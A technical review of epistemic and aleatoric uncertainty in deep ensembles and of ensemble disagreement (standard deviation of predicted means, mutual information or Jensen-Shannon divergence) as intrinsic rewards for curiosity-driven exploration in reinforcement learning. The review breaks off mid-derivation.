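# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in ensembles: standard deviation and Jensen-Shannon divergence as signals for exploration

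## Curious agents, learned models and two kinds of uncertainty

In machine learning, *aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in an outcome, which more data does not remove, and *epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing which model of the outcome is right, which suitable data can reduce. The distinction matters in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by acting and receiving rewards. An agent that collects its own data should explore where that data can reduce its uncertainty, rather than where outcomes are merely random. One common way to tell these situations apart is to train several neural networks, called an ensemble, on the same task and measure how far their predictions differ. Two measures of this difference are the standard deviation of the networks' predicted means and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares the whole probability distributions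 that the networks predict.

These agents learn a model of their world. At each step, the agent observes a state *s* (such as the joint angles of a robot arm or the pixels of a game screen), takes an action *a*, and arrives in a next state *s′*. A neural network can learn from a record of these transitions the distribution *p(s′ | s, a)*, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent can then test plans in the model before trying them in the world. However, *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019) warns that a large network may extrapolate wrongly outside its training data.

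This training data comes only from places the agent has reached, so the agent needs some rule for choosing where to go next. The task's own reward is often too rare to guide this choice. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a virtual maze of nine rooms, started the agent in the room furthest from the goal, and gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. An agent trained on this reward alone did not find the goal in any trial, so it never received a reward to learn from.

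The usual remedy is an *intrinsic reward*, a reward that the agent gives itself for visiting informative states. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the total as

$$r(s,a) = r^e(s,a) + \eta\, r^i(s,a),$$

where $r^e$ is the reward from the task, $r^i$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\eta$ sets how much exploration counts. Some agents explore on intrinsic reward alone for a while. In the benchmark that Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, released, an agent explores for up to two million steps without any task, and then has 100,000 steps to learn a particular one.

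The agent still needs a way to tell which states are informative. In a small world it can count its visits and favour the states it has seen least, but when the states are camera images, hardly any recur exactly.

### Prediction error and the noisy TV

An obvious candidate for the intrinsic reward is the model's prediction error. Burda and colleagues define it as $-\log p(s' \mid s,a)$, which is high when the model assigned a low probability to what happened. If the model predicts a normal distribution of fixed width, this amounts to the squared distance between the predicted and actual next states. The error tends to be large where the agent has spent little time and to shrink with practice, after which the agent moves on. With this reward added, the agent in the nine-room maze typically ended up reaching the goal every time. On 48 Atari games, with the score left out of the reward, the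 better of two curious agents still outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of them.

The scheme breaks down when part of the world is random. Suppose one room contains a fair die that rolls whenever the agent looks. The guess that minimises average squared error is 3.5, and its average squared error stays at 35/12, or about 2.9, however many rolls the agent sees. In a room where nothing changes, the error falls towards zero as the model learns the room. An agent that maximises prediction error therefore ends up at the die. Researchers use the term *noisy-TV problem* for a curious agent's tendency to get stuck watching something unpredictable from which it can learn nothing. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces both the problem and the idea of curiosity rewards to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991.

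Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by putting a television in their maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a version of the trap in which the unavoidable prediction error can be calculated exactly. In a 30-by-30 grid, some cells always show the same picture, while others show 200 pixels that turn on or off at random on every visit. The best prediction for each random pixel is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the distance between the best prediction and the observation is always √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07.

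Random observations can severely reduce exploration. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) used MountainCar, a simple control task about driving a car out of a valley, and added an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. An agent rewarded for prediction error covered 90.9% of the possible states without the extra action and 12.8% with it. This agent measured its errors in features designed to ignore whatever it could not affect, but such features give little protection when the agent's own action produces the noise. An agent rewarded for the variance of an ensemble's predictions lost much less coverage, falling from 91.2% to 61.0%.

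*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four reasons why a prediction may be bad: the model has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks necessary information or is too simple, or training has failed to find the best version of the model. Prediction error is a good guide to exploration only when it comes from a shortage of examples.

### Randomness and ignorance

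The roll of a fair die is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because an agent can know the die perfectly and still not know the next number. If the agent has never entered a room, its uncertainty about where the furniture stands is epistemic. The arrangement may not be random at all, and a single look would reveal it. *Alea* is Latin for dice and *episteme* is Greek for knowledge, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that in classification, a model that had the exact distribution of the outcome would have no epistemic uncertainty left, even if several outcomes remained possible.

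A single predicted probability does not show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a coin. An observer who is certain that the coin is fair predicts heads with probability 1/2. An observer who knows nothing about the coin, and considers every chance of heads α between 0 and 1 equally likely, averages over all of them and gets

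$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The two observers make identical predictions, but the ignorant one would learn a lot from a hundred tosses and the informed one would learn nothing. This difference appears only in the spread of the models that each observer still considers possible, and averaging those models' predictions hides it.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the model can observe. A die obeys ordinary mechanics, so its roll is aleatoric only relative to a model that does not track the microscopic details, as Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*. They make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, which standard theory holds to be random however much one measures. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the same effect in a classification problem, where two classes overlap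 when the model sees one feature of each object but separate cleanly when it also sees a second. A model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so adding the feature raises epistemic uncertainty while lowering aleatoric uncertainty. Researchers still dispute how to define epistemic uncertainty, as the title of *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows, but the working definitions are clear enough to use for an agent with fixed sensors.

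### Deep ensembles

To act on the distinction, an agent needs a model that can express both uncertainties. The most widely used is the *deep ensemble*, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe it as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, though one whose lead narrows when the individual networks are properly calibrated.

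The construction starts with a single network that has two outputs. Given an input *x*, here a state and an action, member *i* of the ensemble outputs a predicted mean $\mu_i(x)$ and a predicted noise $\sigma_i(x)$, which together define a normal distribution over the next outcome *y*. When the outcome has several dimensions, the network can output a mean and a noise level for each. Training minimises the *negative log-likelihood*, a penalty that is large when the actual outcome was improbable under the prediction:

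$$-\log p_i(y \mid x) = \frac{\log \sigma_i^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu_i(x))^2}{2\sigma_i^2(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

The fraction with the squared error pulls the predicted mean towards the data. It divides by the predicted variance, so a miss adds less to the loss where the network predicts a lot of noise. The logarithm grows with the predicted noise, which keeps the network from lowering its loss by predicting enormous noise everywhere. If the prediction misses by 2, the two terms add up to 2.00 with σ = 1, about 1.19 with σ = 2, and about 1.51 with σ = 4. The loss is lowest when the predicted noise matches the size of the typical miss. Since $\sigma_i$ is a function of the input, the network can also learn *heteroscedastic noise*, which varies in size from one state to another, such as large noise at the die and close to zero in the quiet room.

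Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this approach to curiosity on pairs of handwritten digits. The same image always followed a 0, while a random digit from 2 to 9 followed a 1. They trained one network on squared error and another on a loss with a predicted mean and variance, and subtracted the predicted variance from the second network's reward. The first network kept giving much larger rewards for the random pairs. The second learned to predict high variance for them, and its rewards for the two kinds of pair ended up equal.

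So one network can learn how noisy a familiar place is, but its noise estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar places, because training fits $\sigma_i$ only to errors on states in the data. In a room the agent has never entered, the predicted noise is an extrapolation and may well be small.

This is why an ensemble has more than one network. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train *M* networks independently, each with its own random initial weights and data order, and recommend *M* = 5 as a default. They then average the predicted distributions, with weight 1/*M* each, to form a *mixture*. The ensemble needs *M* times the computation and memory of a single network.

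Where data are plentiful, successful training brings the members' predictions close together, because straying from the data would increase a member's loss. Where there are no data, the loss does not constrain predictions directly, and each member's output depends on how its weights extrapolate. Gillis and Trappenberg report that networks with different random starts usually reach distinct solutions separated by regions of high loss, so there is some reason to expect their extrapolations to differ. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points from the curve *y = x³*, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that combining several networks improved the predicted uncertainty most at inputs far from the points. However, the loss does not reward members for differing, so networks of the same design may extrapolate in the same way and agree even where none of them has data.

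Training members on different data also makes them differ. In *bootstrap resampling*, each member gets its own training set, made of *N* random draws with replacement from the *N* recorded examples. A given example appears at least once with probability $1-(1-1/N)^N$, so for large *N* each member sees about 63% of the distinct examples, some of them several times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) builds its ensembles this way. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead give every member all the data. They found that resampling made their results worse, presumably because neural networks benefit from more data and already differ enough through their random starts. *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also treats resampling as unnecessary.

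The choice affects what disagreement means. Haußmann and colleagues separate *training variability*, the differences between runs on the same data, from *data variability*, the differences that would arise if the data had been different. Members that share all the data can differ only through the randomness of training. Resampling also imitates data variability, but makes the members weaker. Either way, the disagreement among the *M* networks is measured with the same mathematics.

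### Entropy and divergence

Two quantities from information theory make it possible to state what the agent is after. *Entropy* is the average surprise of a distribution, here in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

$$H(p) = -\int p(y)\log p(y)\,dy.$$

For outcomes that one can list, a sum replaces the integral, and a fair die has an entropy of log 6, about 1.79 nats. A normal distribution has entropy $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, which depends on its width and not at all on its mean. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is the average extra surprise from predicting with a distribution *q* when the outcomes really come from *p*:

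$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,dy.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping *p* and *q* generally changes its value.

With these the noisy-TV problem fits on one line. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution of the next state and *q* the model's prediction. The average reward for prediction error is what *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, identifies as the cross-entropy between the two, and it splits into

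$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[-\log q] = H(p^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,q).$$

Learning can remove the divergence but not the entropy, which comes from the environment. Once the model is perfect, only the entropy remains, so Burda and colleagues conclude that even an agent with a perfect model will seek out the most random transitions it can find.

The divergence alone would be an excellent intrinsic reward, but the agent cannot compute it because it does not know $p^*$. Instead, for any state and action it might try, it has *M* guesses at $p^*$, each with its own predicted mean and predicted noise. The hope is that these guesses scatter where the model is still wrong. A reward has to be a single number, and there are many ways to reduce *M* distributions to one, so the question is which number the agent should maximise.

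## How an ensemble's total uncertainty is split in two

The spread of the mixture is the ensemble's total uncertainty about the next outcome. An agent that maximised this total would still get stuck at the noisy TV. Two standard formulas split the total into the noise that the members predict, which estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between the members, which estimate the epistemic uncertainty. One formula measures uncertainty as variance and the other as entropy.

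### Splitting the variance

To draw an outcome from the mixture, pick a member *i* at random, each with probability 1/*M*, and then draw *y* from that member's distribution. The mean of the mixture is the average of the predicted means, $\bar\mu$. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so the average of $y^2$ under member *i* is $\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2$. Averaging this over the members and subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ gives the variance of the mixture:

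$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac1M\sum_i(\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2)-\bar\mu^2 = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i\sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

This is the *law of total variance* applied to an ensemble. The variance of the mixture equals the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. The derivation uses only each member's mean and variance, so it holds for predicted distributions of any shape. Gillis and Trappenberg credit the ensemble version to Lakshminarayanan and colleagues.

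Suppose three members predict means of 1, 2 and 3, each with a predicted noise of 0.5. The average squared noise is 0.25. The means lie 1, 0 and 1 away from their average of 2, so their variance is 2/3, or 0.667. The mixture's variance is the sum of the two, 0.917, of which 73% is epistemic. Three members that all predicted a mean of 2 with a noise of 0.957 would produce a mixture with the same variance, but none of it would be epistemic.

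If *y* is a distance in metres, these variances are in square metres. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, suggest taking square roots to return to metres. In the example this gives 0.957 for the total, 0.5 for the aleatoric part and 0.816 for the epistemic part. The square roots of the two parts don't sum to the square root of the total, so the split is exact only for variances.

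### Splitting the entropy

The same argument works with entropy, and it then covers yes/no events and categories as well as numbers. Write $\bar p$ for the mixture. Its entropy is the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the members is the aleatoric part:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;i)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

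The remainder $I(y;i)$ is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the identity of the member that produced it. On average, learning the member's identity would lower the uncertainty about the outcome by this amount. For an ensemble with equal weights, it is also the JSD between the members' predictions.

If two members of an ensemble both predict a probability of 0.5 for a yes/no event, their mixture also predicts 0.5 and has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats. Each member has the same entropy, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If one member predicts 0.05 and the other 0.95, the mixture still predicts 0.5 and the total uncertainty is still 0.693 nats. But each member's prediction is close to 0 or 1, so its entropy is only 0.199 nats, which leaves about 0.495 nats of epistemic uncertainty.

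Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much observing the outcome would reduce the uncertainty about which member is right. In the example of the two disagreeing members, each has a probability of 1/2 of being right before the outcome is known, which is an uncertainty of 0.693 nats. If the event happens, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the second member is right to 0.95, and the uncertainty falls to 0.199 nats. The drop is again 0.495 nats, and it is the same if the event does not happen.

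Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used this symmetry to choose training data. In active learning, a program picks which examples to have labelled, and the ideal pick most reduces its uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing that reduction directly requires updating the model for every candidate example and every possible label, and calculating the entropy of a distribution over a very large number of parameters. Houlsby and colleagues computed the same quantity from the entropies of the predictions, which needs only the current model. Their criterion favours inputs where the individual models are confident but disagree, making the averaged prediction uncertain, so they named it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. They point out that choosing by total entropy instead can make a learner repeatedly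 pick inputs with noisy labels.

Depeweg and colleagues turned the formula into a general way to split predictive uncertainty and tested it on data with heteroscedastic noise, meaning noise whose size changes with the input. They used a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of an ensemble's list of *M* networks. The data followed the curve 7 sin *x* plus noise, and the 750 training inputs clustered around −4, 0 and 4. The epistemic part was highest in the gaps between the clusters, where data were scarce, but total entropy did not pick out these gaps.

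The model then chose new data for 150 rounds and was scored by the log-likelihood of its predictions on held-out data, where higher is better. It scored −1.79 when it chose by epistemic uncertainty and −1.92 when it chose by total entropy. In a simulated task with complicated random movements, the scores were 1.18 and 0.57. On a third problem, where total and epistemic uncertainty rose in the same places, the two criteria did about equally well. So the split helps when aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are high in different places.

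### Why the average noise counts as aleatoric

Each ensemble member is a complete hypothesis about the world. If that hypothesis were correct, there would be nothing left to learn about the model, and any uncertainty in its prediction would be randomness in the outcome. For this reason, *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) treats the entropy under a fixed hypothesis as aleatoric. It averages this entropy over the hypotheses because the learner does not know which one is correct. The average of the $\sigma_i^2$ is aleatoric for the same reason.

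With a single network, *M* equals 1, the mixture is that network's own prediction, and the epistemic term is zero by construction. The network behaves as if it knew the true distribution. Its predicted noise may still contain some ignorance, because training matches $\sigma^2$ to the size of the network's misses. If the true mean is $\mu^*$ and the true noise is $\sigma^*$, the average squared miss is

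$$\mathbb{E}[(y-\mu)^2] = (\sigma^*)^2 + (\mu^*-\mu)^2.$$

If a network's prediction is off by 1 and the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the network lowers its loss by predicting a variance of 1.25. Only 0.25 of that is randomness, but you can't tell this from the total alone. The rest comes from the network's error, which better training or more data might remove.

The training loss can also make such errors persist. Each example shifts the predicted mean in proportion to $(y-\mu)/\sigma^2$, so doubling the predicted standard deviation $\sigma$ cuts the shift to a quarter. Gillis and Trappenberg note that training therefore neglects regions that the network already fits badly, and that modified losses can correct this. Using an ensemble does not fully solve the problem, because if all members miss the true mean in the same way, the shared error is included in their average predicted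 noise but not in the variance of their means.

### Conflict is not the same as ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) make the best-known criticism of the entropy split, in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They accept the mathematics but show that the resulting measures lack several properties one would want from measures of uncertainty. For instance, epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner knows nothing. The observer who considers every chance of heads equally likely has a total uncertainty of 0.693 nats about the next toss. The average entropy over the possible coins is 0.5 nats, so the mutual information is only 0.193 nats, or 28% of the total. An observer who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which, knows more about the coin but has 0.693 nats of mutual information, the highest possible epistemic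 score.

Wimmer and colleagues also want epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when a belief shifts without becoming wider or narrower, but mutual information can change. It is 0.082 nats for two members that predict probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.119 nats for two that predict 0.55 and 0.95, although both pairs are 0.4 apart. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

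These scores do make sense, though, for an agent choosing its next observation. One toss is enough to tell a two-headed coin from a two-tailed one, but it reveals little about the bias of a completely unknown coin, even if a hundred tosses would reveal a lot. Wimmer and colleagues themselves note that Houlsby and colleagues had a slightly different purpose, to reduce uncertainty about the model. The objection is stronger against treating the score as a measure of everything the agent does not know.

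Their objection to the aleatoric part applies to any use. The members' average entropy depends on what the members believe, and it can be higher or lower than the true randomness. A completely ignorant learner can infer only that the true entropy of a coin toss is between 0 and 0.693 nats, but the formula gives 0.5. Adding the parts is also a problem, because if total and epistemic uncertainty should both start at the same maximum, the aleatoric part has to start at zero, even for a fair coin.

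Wimmer and colleagues tested this split on ensembles of ten image classifiers. As the training set grew from 1% to 100% of the available images, the aleatoric estimate should have risen toward a constant. In three of four cases, counting both ensembles and another method, it started high and fell, so part of the uncertainty attributed to noise came from a lack of data. When they shrank the images to 3 by 3 pixels, the aleatoric estimate rose as expected, but the epistemic estimate stayed low and nearly constant while accuracy fell sharply.

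### Comparing members with each other

One reply was to change what each member's prediction is compared with. Mutual information equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from each member to the mixture. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that this treats the mixture as if it were the truth. When one member says 0.05 and the other 0.95, the mixture says 0.5, which neither member believes. They compare the members with each other instead:

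$$K = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_i\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,p_j).$$

The aleatoric part stays the same. *K* is never smaller than the mutual information, and the difference is the average divergence from the mixture to each member. The table gives both measures, in nats, for several pairs of members predicting a yes/no event.

| Members' probabilities | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information | Pairwise measure *K* |
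|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.169 |
| 0.55 and 0.95 | 0.562 | 0.443 | 0.119 | 0.274 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 | 1.325 |
| 0.001 and 0.999 | 0.693 | 0.008 | 0.685 | 3.446 |

The last two rows show the main weakness of *K*. It has no upper limit, so one member that gives almost no probability to an outcome can dominate the score. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a variant that replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence in each pair with the bounded JSD, though they do not claim that it works best in practice. In both versions, the number of comparisons grows with the square of *M*. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) offers a score for classifiers that takes less computation. It compares the gap between the two most likely classes with the members' disagreement about them.

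The experiments do not settle which measure is better. Schweighofer and colleagues used each epistemic measure to tell ordinary ImageNet photographs from unusual ones. The score was the probability that an unusual photograph received higher uncertainty than an ordinary one, where guessing scores 0.5. For an ensemble of complete, separately trained networks, mutual information scored 0.717 and *K* scored 0.718 on one set of unusual images, and 0.890 and 0.880 on another. *K*'s gains over mutual information were larger for approximations that need less compute, such as ensembles whose members share all but the last layer.

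*K* did worse at choosing training data, a task closer to what an exploring agent does. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) trained an ensemble of five networks on 20 handwritten digits, then used each measure to choose five more at a time. Mutual information was the best of the epistemic measures and *K* was among the worst. But choosing by average member entropy, supposedly the part of the uncertainty that data cannot reduce, also worked well, and random choice beat every measure until the ensemble had about 100 digits. On a harder set of clothing images, total entropy and average member entropy both beat all the epistemic measures. These datasets may contain little label noise, in which case an ambiguous image is often one that the networks have not yet learned.

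### Whether the two estimates come apart in practice

If the two parts measured different things, they should often rank inputs differently, but in tests on image datasets they ranked them similarly. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, NeurIPS 2024) applied the entropy split to twelve methods that, like ensembles, produce a range of predictions for each input. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, where 1 means that the two orders are identical. On the smaller images of CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve.

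Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and the networks' epistemic uncertainty about them is therefore higher. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. They also found a pair of estimators with a correlation of only 0.15, by pairing an ordinary network's uncertainty with a separate detector trained to spot unfamiliar images. So the high correlations came from the formulas as well as the data. *Position* (2025) points out that, as a result, each estimate does the other's intended task about as well as the other does.

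Later results are more mixed, though ensembles did better than most methods. In the 2024 experiments by Schweighofer and colleagues, many measures ranked familiar images similarly, but their rank correlations were very low on images from a different collection. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) trained 19 combinations of models to outline structures in medical scans. They tested whether, as theory predicts, epistemic estimates were better at detecting unfamiliar scans and aleatoric estimates were better at predicting disagreement between doctors. This held for most models and tasks, and ensembles of five networks separated the two kinds of uncertainty most clearly.

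*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the remaining correlation follows from arithmetic. Suppose each of five members gives "yes" a probability of either 0% or 100%. They can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the epistemic part can only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats. A positive value below 0.500 requires at least one member to give a probability between 0% and 100%, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. If four members give "yes" a 0% chance and the fifth gives it a 10% chance, the aleatoric part is 0.065 nats and the epistemic part is only 0.033.

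These forbidden combinations occur only where the aleatoric part is below log(2)/*M*, or 0.139 nats for five members. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues proved the shape of the boundary for two classes and conjecture that it holds for more. The boundary helps explain why the epistemic share shrinks in large networks, which tend to be very confident. In the researchers' experiments, this share fell to about 20% of total uncertainty for the largest networks and rose when members were added. The entropy split is still used, for example in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation that applies it to ensembles of ten in its benchmark.

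An agent that predicts positions or joint angles can use the variance split, which has no such forbidden region because a member can combine any mean with any noise level. Any correlation between the two parts must then come from the data or the training. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) reports that estimates from the law of total variance are often significantly correlated, more than the scarcity of noisy examples would justify. *HybridFlow* (2025) compared networks that learn a mean and a noise level together, as deep ensembles do, with a design that models the noise separately. The joint networks' estimates were more strongly correlated, and the separate noise model lowered the rank correlation to 0.149 in one comparison.

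## The standard deviation of the members' predicted means

The epistemic term of the variance split can serve as an intrinsic reward on its own. To compute it for a state and an action, run every member, keep its predicted mean $\mu_i$, discard its predicted noise $\sigma_i$, and measure how far the means spread:

$$\text{SD of the means} = \sqrt{\frac1M\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}.$$

Many agents use the variance instead of the SD, and some divide by *M* − 1 instead of *M*. When the members predict a single number, neither choice changes which state scores highest. But when rewards add up along a path, using the variance can change which path scores highest. One step with an SD of 3 earns more than two steps with an SD of 2 each if the reward is the variance (9 against 8), but less if the reward is the SD (3 against 4).

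### Several dimensions and their units

A next state usually has many dimensions, such as the position and speed of every joint. The predicted means are then vectors, and their spread is a covariance matrix Σ, with the variance of each dimension on its diagonal. The usual way to reduce it to one number is the *trace*, the sum of that diagonal:

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) = \frac1M\sum_i\|\mu_i-\bar\mu\|^2.$$

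The trace of the covariance matrix of the members' predicted means is the average squared distance between those predictions and their mean. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022) uses it to reward a simulated robot arm for playing with blocks. Dividing the trace by the number of dimensions gives the average variance per dimension, which ranks states in the same order.

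Both versions depend on the choice of units. If a designer switches one position from metres to millimetres, its SD grows a thousandfold and its variance a millionfold, and the agent explores as if nothing else mattered. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by dividing each dimension's change by a fixed scale computed from the data before the members learn to predict it. (Their agent uses disagreement as a reason to distrust imagined steps, but the arithmetic is the same.)

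Learned features make the problem harder because they have no natural units. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) uses a representation made of two learned factors, where only their product has a meaning. One can rotate or enlarge the first factor and undo the change in the second, so two networks could make identical predictions with very different vectors. The method therefore gives all members the same second factor and measures disagreement in the long-term reward they predict for an action.

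### Disagreement as an intrinsic reward

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five networks to predict features of the next state. Each network has its own random start and its own bootstrap sample, and minimises squared error. The members output only a mean, so there is no predicted noise to discard. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their outputs:

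$$r^i(s,a) = \frac1M\sum_i\|\mu_i(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\|^2.$$

This reward should avoid the noisy TV because, after enough rolls of the die, every member predicts about 3.5. The variance between members then falls towards zero, even though their squared errors do not. Comparing predictions rather than errors matters because members can disagree and still have the same error. If the die shows 4, members that predicted 3 and 5 have the same squared error but disagree by 2. Pathak and colleagues also tried the variance of the errors as a reward, and it did significantly worse.

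The next state does not appear in the formula, so an agent can compute the reward for an action before taking it. Plan2Explore, the agent introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020), relies on this property. From camera images, it learns a model that generates sequences of future states, and it also trains five small networks to predict features of the next image. The reward is again the variance of the predicted means, but with *M* − 1 instead of *M* in the denominator, which makes every reward 25% larger for five members. The agent trains its exploration policy entirely on generated sequences, so it heads for places it expects to be new, whereas an agent rewarded for prediction error learns that a place is surprising only after visiting it.

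### Why the variance can stand in for information gain

Sekar and colleagues derive their reward from the *expected information gain*, which for an ensemble is the mutual information, the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the members. Squared-error training in effect assumes that each member predicts a normal distribution with the same fixed noise σ, so every member has entropy $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$ in every state. Subtracting a constant does not change which action is best, so the agent only has to maximise the entropy of the mixture. That entropy has no closed formula, but it grows as the means move apart and the members' distributions overlap less. Sekar and colleagues therefore replace it with the variance of the means.

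Jeong and colleagues make the last step more precise. Write *V* for the variance of the means, so that the mixture has variance σ² + *V*. Of all distributions with a given variance, the normal distribution has the largest entropy, so the information gain *I* satisfies

$$I \le \tfrac12\log\!\big(2\pi e(\sigma^2+V)\big)-\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2) = \tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{V}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

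The right-hand side is an upper bound on the information gain. It rises with *V*, which is why they call the variance a monotone proxy for information gain, but the gain itself can fall when *V* rises. The bound is tight when the members nearly agree and loose when they are far apart. Suppose σ is 1 and five members predict 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The variance is 200, and one observation almost certainly identifies the right member, so the information gain is about log 5, or 1.61 nats. If four members predict 0 and the fifth predicts 50, the variance doubles to 400, but the information gain is only 0.50 nats, because the observation usually just confirms the majority.

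With several dimensions, the trace also loses information about how the variance is divided among directions. The bound becomes a sum of such logarithms, one for each independent direction of disagreement. When σ is 1, variances of 1 and 1 give a bound of 0.69 nats, while variances of 2 and 0 give 0.55. Both pairs have a trace of 2, so the trace cannot distinguish them, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge.

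An agent can probably tolerate these approximations. The more serious condition is that σ must be the same everywhere. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026), which adopts Plan2Explore's noise model, explicitly uses one noise level for all members and dimensions and never learns it. If the noise differs from state to state, the members' entropy is no longer a constant that the agent can ignore, and σ² in the bound changes too. A variance of 1 then earns the same variance reward everywhere, although it allows up to 0.80 nats where σ is 0.5 and at most 0.02 nats where σ is 5.

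Sekar and colleagues remark that their approach also applies to heteroscedastic noise, where it measures the information gain about the mean. This seems to overstate what the variance measures. The variance reflects the ensemble's uncertainty about the mean, but it doesn't account for the fact that a single noisy observation provides less information about the mean than a clean one.

*Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023) uses the logarithm as its reward instead. It proves that, for a fixed σ, the variance and the logarithm are each at most a constant multiple of the other, so its theoretical results cover both. It also notes that the logarithmic form extends naturally to heteroscedastic noise, because it weighs epistemic uncertainty against aleatoric uncertainty. Joseph and colleagues also put a noise estimate inside a logarithm with the members' disagreement, and they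 subtract whatever disagreement the earlier steps of an imagined path already cover. But their noise estimate is a single running average over the training data, so it dampens small disagreements in all states alike and cannot mark a particular state as noisy.

### How noise leaks into the spread

Even though the measure discards the predicted noise, the real noise affects it through the training data. Suppose the agent has taken the same action in the same state *n* times, and the outcomes have standard deviation σ. A flexible network trained on squared error predicts the average of the outcomes in its training set. The variance of an average of *n* independent outcomes is

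$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n y_k\right) = \frac{1}{n^2}\cdot n\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With bootstrap resampling, each member averages roughly *n* draws from the *n* recorded outcomes. These draws vary about as much as the outcomes themselves, and each member makes its own, so the members' averages differ from one another by about the same amount:

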